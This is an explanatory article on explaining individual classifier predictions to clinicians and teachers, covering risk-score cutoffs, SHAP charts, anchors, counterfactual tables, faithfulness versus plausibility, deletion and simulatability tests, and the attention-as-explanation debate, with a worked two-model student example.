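# Explaining individual classifier predictions to clinicians and teachers: attention maps, SHAP values and written rationales

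## Single predictions, their explanations and the people who read them

A classifier is a computer model that assigns a case to a category or scores how likely it is to belong there. Researchers build classifiers to estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse, and school districts use them to estimate which students may fail a course or drop out. A doctor or teacher can rarely tell from the score alone why a patient or student received it, so developers often add an explanation in the form of coloured words or image regions, a bar chart, or a written reason. The field of building and studying these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

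Predictions need explanations because of the size of the models. Many models can weigh dozens or hundreds of factors at once, which makes it too hard for a person to follow how they work, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025).

### Features, risk scores and cutoffs

A classifier works from features, the inputs it receives about each case, such as a lab value, an attendance figure or a word in a clinical note. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) describes a small classifier for patients with chronic heart failure. Its seven features are all blood values, including sodium, haemoglobin and NT-proBNP, a marker that rises when the heart is under strain. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on 173 sets of laboratory results from a German university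 hospital. For a new set of results, the model gives the probability that the patient is decompensating, meaning that the failing heart can no longer meet the body's needs. In the planned system, a probability of up to 33% leads to routine checks, one from 34% to 66% leads to closer monitoring, and one above 67% alerts the cardiologist, who can change that threshold. The model classified 90% of its test cases correctly, but the researchers consider it unfit for real clinics because the dataset was small and incomplete.

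*Identifying Students At Risk Using Prior Performance Versus a Machine Learning Algorithm* (Cattell and Bruch, 2021) defines a student's risk score as the predicted probability of an outcome, such as chronic absence, in the coming quarter of the school year. Someone must choose a cutoff before a score can be used to flag a student. In the paper's Pittsburgh data, a cutoff of 0.43 marked 27% of students as at high risk of chronic absence. The paper also tried a cutoff that marked only the top 10%, using the same scores. So when a parent asks why the school flagged a child, the answer depends partly on the model and partly on a decision about how many children the district can help.

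Scales also differ, sometimes in direction. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), whose results the state stopped providing in October 2023, scored students from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of earlier students with very similar data had graduated on time. The score thus applied past students' graduation rate to a current student. The GRAD score in *Early Warning*, a tool from the school-records software vendor Infinite Campus, runs from 50 to 150, and higher scores are again better.

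### Explaining one case and explaining the model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all its cases. Cattell and Bruch gave a global explanation when they remarked that school records were the strongest predictors in the Pittsburgh model. This does not explain why one student got a high score, since the model also used child-welfare and justice-system records, either of which could have mattered more for that student. Clinicians seem to want both kinds of explanation. For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital, who expected to see which variables mattered for the individual patient and which mattered across the population.

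Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them. A short scoring rule adds up points for a few conditions, and a small decision tree leads through a series of yes/no questions to an answer. Pittsburgh already had an even simpler set of flags for students who in the past quarter had missed more than 10% of school days, failed a course, fallen to a grade point average of 2.2 or below, or received an out-of-school suspension. A counsellor who sees the absence flag knows the whole reason for it. *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* (Christie, Jarratt and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential scheme of this type, known as "ABC" for attendance, behaviour and course performance. Hospitals have long used similar rules to spot deteriorating patients, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that such rules do not count as opaque.

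A score's appearance doesn't show whether a person could interpret the model behind it. A GRAD score, for example, could easily be mistaken for a points total. Schaaf and Budijono's *Understanding the GRAD Score*, a presentation from the vendor's data science team, lists as its first myth the belief that the score is a running sum of weighted inputs.

When nobody can read a model, developers run a further procedure on the finished model and show its output, which is called a post-hoc explanation. This does not change the model or its accuracy, which is one reason Haas and colleagues chose post-hoc methods for their study. However, the explanation can be wrong about the model, in which case researchers call it unfaithful. A readable model avoids that problem, though researchers disagree about how much accuracy developers lose by using one. In Pittsburgh, the loss was small for some purposes.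 The simple flags caught 55% of the cases of chronic absence, and the algorithm caught 57% when it flagged the same number of students.

### Highlights, bar charts and sentences

Highlighting is the natural way to explain predictions about text and images. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fake-news classifier with an explanation that marks words in the text and weights each by how much it raises or lowers the probability of "fake". On a scan, the equivalent is a heat map, which colours the regions that the explanation method rates as important.

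Readers can overestimate how much a highlighted image region explains. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a highlighted patch in which a doctor recognises the shape of a kidney. Single pixels have no meaning, and the doctor has no access to the patterns the model has formed from them, so the doctor cannot tell whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the patch. Clinical measurements such as glucose and body mass index have names, so when an explanation singles them out, a clinician at least knows what it refers to and can consider whether it makes sense.

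Bar charts suit that second sort of data. Haas and colleagues showed 15 heart professionals (twelve cardiologists, two nurses and an internist) a chart of SHAP values for one patient. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the gap between this prediction and a reference prediction. Twelve of the 15 ranked the chart first among three formats, mostly because they could read it quickly. But seven were unsure at some point what it meant, and one cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." The ranking shows what these readers liked after a short introduction and a single case, and is not evidence of what the random forest relied on.

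Two bar charts can also look alike but measure different things. Infinite Campus offers school staff an "Opportunity for Change" graph for each student. It has bars for attendance, behaviour, curriculum and stability (how often the student has moved, for instance) and gives the number of points by which each may affect the GRAD score. The same tool computes a "category impact" score by filling in perfect values for one category, such as attendance, while keeping the rest of the student's record. That calculation concerns a hypothetical student with a better record, whereas SHAP values divide up the actual student's score. A teacher who knows one of these charts could easily misread the other.

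Written reasons vary most in how they are produced. The one in the heart-failure study was a short rule called an anchor. If two named blood values meet certain conditions, the model predicts a risk between 67% and 100%. Ten of the 15 professionals found this too simple to be of much use. The internist said, "I already knew that." Others liked the speed, and one thought it would work well in a discharge letter to a general practitioner. A language model, by contrast, can write a reason alongside its own prediction. Palikhe and colleagues call this a self-explanation and class it apart from post-hoc methods because the model generates the text as it answers. The wording of a fluent explanation may not reveal which of these processes produced it.

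### What readers want an explanation for

Clinicians often want to check the model against their own judgement. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not suspected was at risk of one, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a model putting a seemingly well patient in a high-risk category. The clinicians repeatedly said they needed to know which features lay behind a prediction so that they could compare it with their own view of the patient, especially where the two disagreed. A clinician in the HIV-care study *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* would open the explanation if the tool rated a patient high-risk and their own estimate was lower, but doubted it would be worth a click if the two agreed.

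Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found a similar attitude among 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses. The staff saw a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors. Twelve of the 14 spoke of the explanation as a prompt to go and review the patient, to weigh along with everything else they knew. This is a fairly modest use, in which the explanation directs attention and staff still judge the patient's condition themselves. One senior nurse said they would take an accurate alert seriously even with a poor explanation, because finding out what is wrong is the staff's job anyway.

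*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) lists checking for mistakes among the motives for explainable AI in education, along with building the trust of students and teachers and designing help for individual students. But the agencies that supply schools with risk scores emphasize choosing an action most. The Kentucky Department of Education's *Targeted Interventions* presents its tool as a way to see what contributes to a student's risk and where help might achieve most. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction gave the example of a high-risk student with low attendance, for whom the school could choose a programme to improve it.

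Wisconsin's display showed staff separate ratings for attendance, behaviour, mobility and test results beside the overall score. The department's definitions show that these ratings were not a breakdown of the score, although they looked like one. Any student who had missed more than 20 days got a "high" rating for attendance, regardless of how much attendance had contributed to that student's score. The score also drew on the student's school and demographic attributes, which had no ratings. The ratings usefully directed staff towards things that a school might be able to change, but they did not explain the prediction.

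One education expert interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) called the risk score a blunt instrument that students cannot directly use to improve their outcomes. The experts needed something to act on, which the usual lists of important features did not provide. Clinicians have the opposite problem when an explanation appears to recommend something. Haas and colleagues also tried a table of counterfactuals, which showed changed versions of the patient's blood values with the model's risk for each. Some participants could see possible treatment paths in it. One cardiologist feared that it might lead somebody to give a transfusion just to raise haemoglobin, and objected to another hypothetical value because "a sodium of 155 would be incompatible with life". Six of the 15 participants at first mistook the rows for readings from the same patient over time.

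Patients and parents also ask for reasons. The Toronto clinicians saw explanations largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* reports that naming the individual risk factors for a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, helped clinicians explain results to patients. However, a chart made for a specialist may not suit a patient. One of the German cardiologists thought that patients want to know whether they will get worse, get better or stay the same, and have no use for the laboratory figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* likewise says that an endoscopist may need the location of a lesion, while the patient needs a plain account of what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes the options.

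Students may ask harder questions, such as whether race affected their predictions. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin describe learning, in their second-to-last year of high school, that the state had been predicting who would drop out, using race as one of the factors. Schools had received a list of students' names, each labelled green, yellow or red. To answer these students, a teacher would have needed to know about the demographic inputs, which neither the colours nor the four ratings showed.

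### Two models and one student

An invented early-warning system, small enough to check by hand, scores students on three yes/no features. A is yes if the student has missed lessons, B if they have handed in work late, and C if they receive fee support (help with school costs). A higher score means a higher risk, and the school flags any student who scores 60 or more.

Model 1 gives every student 10 points, adds 40 if A and B both hold, and adds 20 if C holds. Model 2 gives every student 10 points, adds 40 if A or B holds, and adds 20 if C holds. The "or" includes the case where both hold, and the 40 points count only once. Writing 1 for yes and 0 for no:

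- Model 1: score = 10 + 40 × (A × B) + 20 × C
- Model 2: score = 10 + 40 × max(A, B) + 20 × C

| Missed lessons (A) | Late work (B) | Fee support (C) | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 | 10 |
| no | no | yes | 30 | 30 |
| yes | no | no | 10 | 50 |
| yes | no | yes | 30 | 70 |
| no | yes | no | 10 | 50 |
| no | yes | yes | 30 | 70 |
| yes | yes | no | 50 | 50 |
| yes | yes | yes | 70 | 70 |

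A student with all three features scores 70 under both models, and the school flags that student whichever model it uses.

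## Faithfulness, plausibility and the tests for each

Suppose the school's software shows a teacher that 40 of this student's 70 points come from missed lessons combined with late work, and that neither would have added anything alone. This explanation is correct under Model 1 but wrong under Model 2, where either feature alone would have added the same 40 points. The teacher would probably find it equally convincing in both cases, and could not tell from its wording or the score which model the school runs.

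Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They worry most about a judge who reads a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, and believes that the model works this way. A text generator that learns from human-written explanations could easily produce such an explanation, because its sentences will sound like human reasons whether or not the model used anything similar.

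Readers can't test faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with an expert's reasons does not work either, because wrong predictions also need explaining, and the expert's reasons support the right answer. If users make better decisions with an explanation, that is also weak evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map over a text that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting predictions whose maps look sensible, although none of the maps is based on what the model used.

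They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to know whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

### Faithful explanations of bad models, and other mismatches

A faithful explanation can describe a bad model. Under both invented models, a student with missed lessons and late work but no fee support scores 50, and the school does not flag them. Fee support raises the score to 70, which is over the cutoff. A faithful explanation would therefore include that the student was flagged because they get help with school costs. Teachers may well object to the model's use of fee support, but that would not make the explanation less faithful.

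Faithfulness also doesn't make an explanation true about causes in the world. If the school withdrew the fee support, the score would fall to 50 and the flag would disappear, but the student would be no better off and quite possibly worse off.

Accuracy is separate from faithfulness and plausibility because it compares predictions with outcomes and doesn't involve explanations. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added a fairness penalty while training a classifier of human-rights judgments. The model classified as well as before, but its SHAP explanations did worse on a test of faithfulness in all five training runs, each with a different random seed.

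An explanation can also be perfectly stable and still unfaithful. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used an edge filter as a control in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The filter highlights the outlines in a picture without using the model, so it gives the same map whatever model the researchers are studying. A faithful explanation should change if a vendor retrains its classifier and the new version uses different features, even when the student's score stays the same.

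### Three meanings of "the model's reasoning"

People who say "this is the model's reasoning" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

They may mean only that the output depends on these inputs. To check this, one changes the inputs and runs the model again.

People who describe a model's reasoning may mean that its internal computation ran in a particular way. Changing inputs can't settle this, because different calculations can give identical outputs. For yes/no features, max(A, B) always equals A + B − A × B, so a programmer could write Model 2 either way and every student would get the same score. Someone has to read the program to tell the versions apart. With a neural network, researchers would have to measure and alter values inside it to see whether the output responds as they predicted. The model-randomisation test, which scrambles a model's learned weights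 to see whether its heat maps change, can show only that the maps depend on those weights somehow. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many researchers assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If "reasoning" means the internal computation, the two ways of writing Model 2 are a counterexample.

Or they may mean that the model weighed these as reasons. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think that people expect something close to this from importance scores, which is to learn how the model treats a feature as evidence for or against a decision. It is hard to show that a model weighed something as a reason, and a fluent sentence giving the reason is not enough. Researchers would need to find something inside the model that represents the consideration,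 and show that altering it moves the answer in the direction the stated reason implies. They would also need to rule out that the model settled the answer first and produced the reason afterwards.

The tests below mostly bear on whether the output depends on the inputs.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the prediction moves. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave two formulas for text classifiers that researchers still use. Here x is the full text, r is the rationale (the passage offered as the explanation), and m is the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. The tester runs the model three times, on the full text, on the text without the rationale, and on the rationale alone. Then:

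- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the passage lowered the predicted probability. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because a passage that is enough by itself loses little of the original probability. Suppose a model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.90 for a full clinical note, 0.35 without the highlighted sentence and 0.85 for that sentence alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good results. Negative comprehensiveness would mean that the model became more confident after the highlighted passage was removed.

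Many methods score every word instead of choosing a passage, so the tester must decide how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results, with random word scores for comparison. On film reviews, random scores gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058. Attention weights, which a model uses to average its internal representations of the words, gave 0.129. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered versions of the text, gave 0.187. By this measure, attention weights were less faithful than LIME, but they agreed better with the passages that people had marked, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

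Deletion is easy to try on the student who has all three features and scores 70. Resetting a feature to "no" removes it:

| Reset to "no" | Fall in Model 1 | Fall in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed lessons (A) | 40 | 0 |
| Late work (B) | 40 | 0 |
| Fee support (C) | 20 | 20 |
| A and B together | 40 | 40 |

In Model 1, the falls from removing each of the three features alone add up to 100, although the student is only 60 points above a student with no features. The test counts the same 40 points twice, because removing either A or B loses all of them. In Model 2, missed lessons and late work each appear irrelevant, because either one is enough to keep the 40 points they carry together. Someone who tested one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that only fee support mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this use of heat maps to an assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently,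 and neither model satisfies it.

Testing every combination would solve the problem for three features, which have only eight combinations, but it is impossible in practice for a clinical note with several hundred words.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree about which explanation is better. Here are two candidate explanations of the same student's score under Model 2, measured in points instead of probabilities:

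| Features listed | Score with only these | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 70 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| A and B | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

Listing missed lessons and fee support scores better on sufficiency, while listing missed lessons and late work scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common measures can disagree in this way. The third measure, infidelity, uses importance scores to predict how the output will change under various edits and averages the squared errors. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on what the explanation claims. A parent who asks whether the listed facts were enough for a flag needs sufficiency. A clinician checking that a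 diagnosis rests on medical evidence should probably care more about comprehensiveness, since a passage can be sufficient even if a hospital's letterhead would have produced the same diagnosis.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The other main weakness of deletion is that it produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a scan with grey patches or a note with a third of its words missing. The model's prediction may then change because of the damage itself rather than the loss of information.

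Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs, but on only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still held most of the information needed, so the first classifier's accuracy fell largely because the altered images looked unlike those it was trained on.

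Hase and colleagues think this argument needs refining. The drop is real in the sense that a particular trained model did react to the replacement, but they object that training never taught the model what the replacement means. They describe a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. Deleting the only word leaves a blank symbol that never occurred in training, so the model's response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Importance scores calculated from that response, and the test results, partly reflect those accidents, which readers don't expect and aren't told about.

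To avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs, Hooker and colleagues delete the supposedly important pixels from all the training and test images, train new models from scratch and measure how much accuracy falls. However, this tests different models from the one in use. It can also miss a feature's importance when other features carry the same information. If a school removed attendance from its data and retrained, the new model might use late work instead and lose no accuracy, even if the old one relied heavily on attendance. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) raises both objections, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure favours blurry maps.

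Hase and colleagues prefer to train the original model to handle deleted words. During training, they add a copy of each text with most of its words removed at random. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, and they found it much more effective than choosing a better replacement for the missing words. They can't guarantee that it removes all influence of the random seed. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier can't use the method unless the vendor retrains the classifier. Other researchers train a separate model just to evaluate explanations, but Hase and colleagues note that it may respond differently from the classifier being explained.

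Gentler edits need no retraining. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes a method that removes a limited number of pieces, picked at random. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses a test that blanks out only part of each word's internal representation, according to the word's importance score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) proposes correcting the result with a score of how normal each edited image looks. But small deletions may leave the duplicate information in place, which is the problem with Model 2, and the correction is only as good as the score it uses.

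*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents ways developers can raise deletion scores by exploiting how models behave on unfamiliar inputs. A good score in a vendor's brochure is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the vendor explains how it deleted parts of the input.

### An expert's reasons and a classifier's evidence

Experts' rationales are a useful check on the idea that a convincing reason must also be what a model needs. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, had 128,649 pathology reports and 99,125 passages that cancer-data specialists had highlighted as evidence for where a tumour began. A passage averages about 14 words, or 4% of a report. The researchers trained the same type of classifier on three kinds of text and tested each version on complete reports:

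| Training text | Accuracy on complete reports |
|---|---|
| Experts' passages only | 80.1% |
| Reports with those passages removed | 88.1% |
| Complete reports | 88.5% |

Removing the passages that experts had highlighted as evidence lowered the classifier's score by only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers also removed every verbatim repeat of those passages, so the classifier must have found other wording that worked almost as well. It scored much worse when given only the highlighted passages. A specialist could reasonably accept a diagnosis based on one of these passages, but for the classifier they were neither sufficient nor, in most cases, necessary.

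The 80.1% probably makes the passages look worse than they are, since a classifier trained on snippets was then applied to reports of several hundred words. Specialists supplied passages only when they disagreed with an automatic coding system's first choice, so the sample may favour difficult reports. Metzner and colleagues also assumed that the passages were plausible because experts had chosen them, and didn't ask other readers. Their paper reverses the sufficiency scale, so that higher is better. None of this undermines the main result that what persuades an expert can be a poor guide to what a classifier uses.

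### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual test changes a feature to another realistic value instead of removing it. The tester works out from the explanation how the prediction should respond, changes only that feature, and runs the model again. In the student example this is the same as deletion, because "no" is an ordinary value for each feature. The difference matters with blood tests, because a classifier that expects seven values can't run on six, and no patient has a sodium level of zero. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) discusses this difficulty for models with a fixed number of inputs.

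The method is especially good at finding influences that an explanation leaves out. Switching fee support from yes to no lowers the score by 20 points, so an explanation that lists only missed lessons and late work has omitted an influence.

Testers need to decide whether they care about the score or the decision. Some count how often the predicted class flips, which hides how much the score changes. In Model 1, resetting missed lessons lowers the student's score from 70 to 30, and resetting fee support lowers it from 70 to 50. Both changes remove the flag, so a flip count treats them as equal.

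Counterfactual edits reduce the problem of unfamiliar inputs but do not remove it, because values that are realistic on their own can still combine into an unrealistic patient. Several blood values tend to move together in illness, so changing one while keeping the rest fixed may give a combination that no laboratory has ever reported. The result also depends on the replacement value the tester picks, since a model's prediction may stay the same after a small fall in sodium but change sharply after a large one.

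### Predicting what the model will do

Simulatability is how well an observer who has an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees the explanation of one prediction and predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is usually the more demanding test, because the observer can't pass just by reading the original output off the explanation.

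*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the counterfactual version in two phases. The observer first predicts the model's new answer from the original input, the model's original answer and the changed input, then predicts again with the explanation added. The explanation gets credit only for the improvement, an idea that *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds into its normalised simulatability gain. For models with numerical features, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) shows the observer SHAP values and a proposed change, and the observer must say whether the prediction will rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or stay about the same.

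Someone who reads that missed lessons and late work both raised a student's score will probably expect the score to fall if the student starts handing in work on time. That expectation is right for Model 1 but wrong for Model 2. The explanation "missed lessons or late work" would lead the reader to the right prediction for Model 2, but it would not show which of the two equivalent formulas the program contains.

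The main weakness is that observers can predict the classifier's output well without using the explanation. Human observers are expensive, so many researchers now use language models instead. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on cases chosen so that the classifier was right on half and wrong on half. An observer who always gave the correct class would therefore score 0.5. Given only a description of the task and the class names, language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations usually brought only small gains.

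Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" created a different shortcut. The best-scoring "explanation" then merely revealed which class each label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including this explanation as a baseline, using more cases that the classifier gets wrong, and trying several language models as observers.

The choice of observer can reverse the result. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five language models as observers to test explanations from models trained to explain their own behaviour. The explanations made the weaker observers better at predicting but the stronger ones worse, because their confident, specific claims about what would change the answer were often wrong.

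## Attention weights as explanations of text and patient records

Attention weights did worse than LIME on DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test, but they agreed better with the passages that people had marked. They also need little extra computation, because a classifier with an attention layer already computes them when it makes a prediction. Developers only need to colour the words by weight to get a heat map. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether such a map explains the prediction.

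### How a classifier computes attention

The text classifiers at the centre of this argument first convert each word into a list of numbers. An encoder then turns these lists into hidden states h₁ to hₙ, one for each of the n positions in the text. A hidden state is the model's internal representation of that position. The rest takes four steps:

- Score each hidden state: eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ)
- Turn the scores into weights: aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))
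- Add up the hidden states by weight: c = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ
- Turn the sum into a prediction: ŷ = σ(θ · c)

Training sets the values of v, W and θ, and σ converts the result into a probability. The second step, the softmax function, turns scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because exp(2.08) is about 8 and exp(0) is 1.

The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so it is natural to read a weight of 0.8 as 80% of the importance. This reading is partly justified, because the model multiplies each hidden state by its weight, and a hidden state with a weight near zero hardly affects the sum.

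### RETAIN and other models of patient records

In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to patient records. Their model uses the diagnosis, medication and procedure codes from the previous 18 months to predict whether a primary-care patient will be diagnosed with heart failure. They compared it to a doctor who reads a patient's record from the latest visit backwards, and presented it as a way to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who doesn't, was 0.87. An ordinary recurrent network (one that reads a sequence step by step) had the same AUC, while logistic regression reached 0.79.

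RETAIN is more careful than a plain heat map. It represents each visit using only that visit's codes, and recurrent networks supply just the weights. There is one weight α for each visit, and a list of weights β for the components of the visit's representation. Choi and colleagues then calculate how much code k in visit j contributed:

contribution = αⱼ × W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) × xⱼₖ

Here Eₖ is the list of numbers that represents the code, ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item, W is the final layer, and x is 1 if the code is present and 0 if not. The contributions and a constant add up to the model's score before the model converts it into a probability. The researchers point out that α alone would show which visit mattered but not why.

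However, the calculation treats α and β as fixed, but in the model they also depend on the codes. When the researchers added two heart medications to one patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 0.2474 to 0.2165. The contributions of two heart diagnoses in the last visit also fell, although the diagnoses themselves had not changed. So a doctor cannot work out from a code's contribution what the risk would be without that code.

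The evidence for RETAIN's interpretability came from one patient. Old skin problems contributed little to the prediction and recent heart problems contributed a lot, as the researchers had expected. This match makes the explanation plausible, but it is a weak test of faithfulness.

Later clinical work adopted the idea with few reservations. *An interpretable risk prediction model for healthcare with pattern attention* describes RETAIN as the first work that could interpret why a model makes particular predictions. *DeepSOFA* presents a model that predicts death in intensive care, with attention weights meant to highlight the most important hours. For one patient who survived, the weights repeatedly highlighted the fifth hour after admission. The researchers then looked at the measurements and found falling creatinine, more urine and better consciousness scores. These may well be the right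 reasons for the prediction, but the weights identified only the hour, and the researchers chose which measurements to treat as the explanation.

Attention weights also have no sign. *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events* acknowledges that they can mark a variable as important without showing whether it raises or lowers the probability of the event.

### Why different weights can give the same output

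Suppose a text has three positions, and each hidden state is a single number. The output is the weighted sum:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| First set of weights | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Second set of weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Third set of weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.26 |

The first two sets of weights would produce very different heat maps, but the output is 0.82 both times because the first two hidden values are equal. The third set changes the output, so the weights are not irrelevant. It also shows that a large weight need not mean a large contribution. Position 3 has 80% of the weight but contributes only 0.08 of the 0.26, less than the 0.09 from each of the other two positions.

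Hidden states are often equal or similar because an encoder usually mixes each word with its neighbours. A bidirectional recurrent network reads the text forwards and backwards, so every hidden state can contain information from the whole text. Attention weights apply to these hidden states, but a heat map shows them on the words at the same positions. In the note "patient denies pain", the hidden state at "pain" may already include the denial. If that position gets most of the weight, the heat map colours "pain", and a doctor could reasonably conclude that the model has missed the word "denies".

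### Jain and Wallace's three tests

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights behave as explanations should. They mostly studied bidirectional recurrent networks, on tasks that included classifying film reviews and news articles, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries. One was to predict whether a summary carried the billing code for diabetes, and the other was to distinguish acute from chronic anaemia. The summaries averaged about 1,900 words in the diabetes task and 2,200 in the anaemia task.

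They first compared the weights with gradient importance, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in each word's input. They used Kendall correlation, which measures how consistently two rankings put pairs of words in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs agree and 0 if as many disagree as agree. On the hospital records, the correlation was between 0.38 and 0.47, which means that about 70% of the pairs were in the same order if there were no ties. Comparing the weights with the effect of deleting each word in turn gave similar correlations, from 0.38 to 0.44.

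Jain and Wallace found much higher correlations, 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia, when they used a simple averaging encoder. This encoder processes each word separately, so a hidden state contains nothing about the neighbouring words. This suggests that a large part of the problem is the mixing of information between words in the encoder, as they suspected.

For the permutation test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states and shuffled the weights among the positions 100 times for each text, recording the median change in the output. In many cases the output barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one or two words. But in the diabetes task, shuffling the weights changed the predictions for positive cases a lot. They think that a few words in those summaries are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that the prediction drops when those words lose their weight.

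Oddly, these same patients had the lowest correlation of the hospital-record groups, at 0.38, probably because Kendall correlation counts every word. In a summary of 1,900 words, disagreement over hundreds of unimportant words can hide agreement on the few that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this weakness but reply that the same noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and word deletion, which was clearly higher.

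Finally, they used a program to search each text for alternative weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). It often found weights with almost no overlap with the originals. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 both times. The diabetes-positive summaries were again an exception, because the search could not move the weights far without changing the prediction.

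### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but rejected two premises behind the other tests.

"Attention is not not Explanation" argues that attention weights offer one possible explanation of a prediction, and that finding another does not make the first one false. A film review in the data has 179 words on average, and the model reduces 179 weights to a single number, so it is hardly surprising that several sets of weights lead to the same number.

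This is a good defence of attention as a plausible explanation, but a weaker one of it as a faithful explanation. A doctor who sees "insulin" highlighted will probably think that the prediction depended on that word. The heat map does not support that conclusion if the model could have made the same prediction with the weight elsewhere. Wiegreffe and Pinter largely concede this, writing that if a model can produce diverse weights for one prediction, looking at attention does not reveal how its inputs lead to its outputs.

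The other premise is that weights inserted by hand are real alternatives to the learned ones. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the parts of the model that compute them and chose new ones separately for each text. No trained model had produced the new weights, and perhaps none would. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore wanted a trained model that produces different weights across a whole dataset. They also wanted to know how much weights vary between ordinary training runs.

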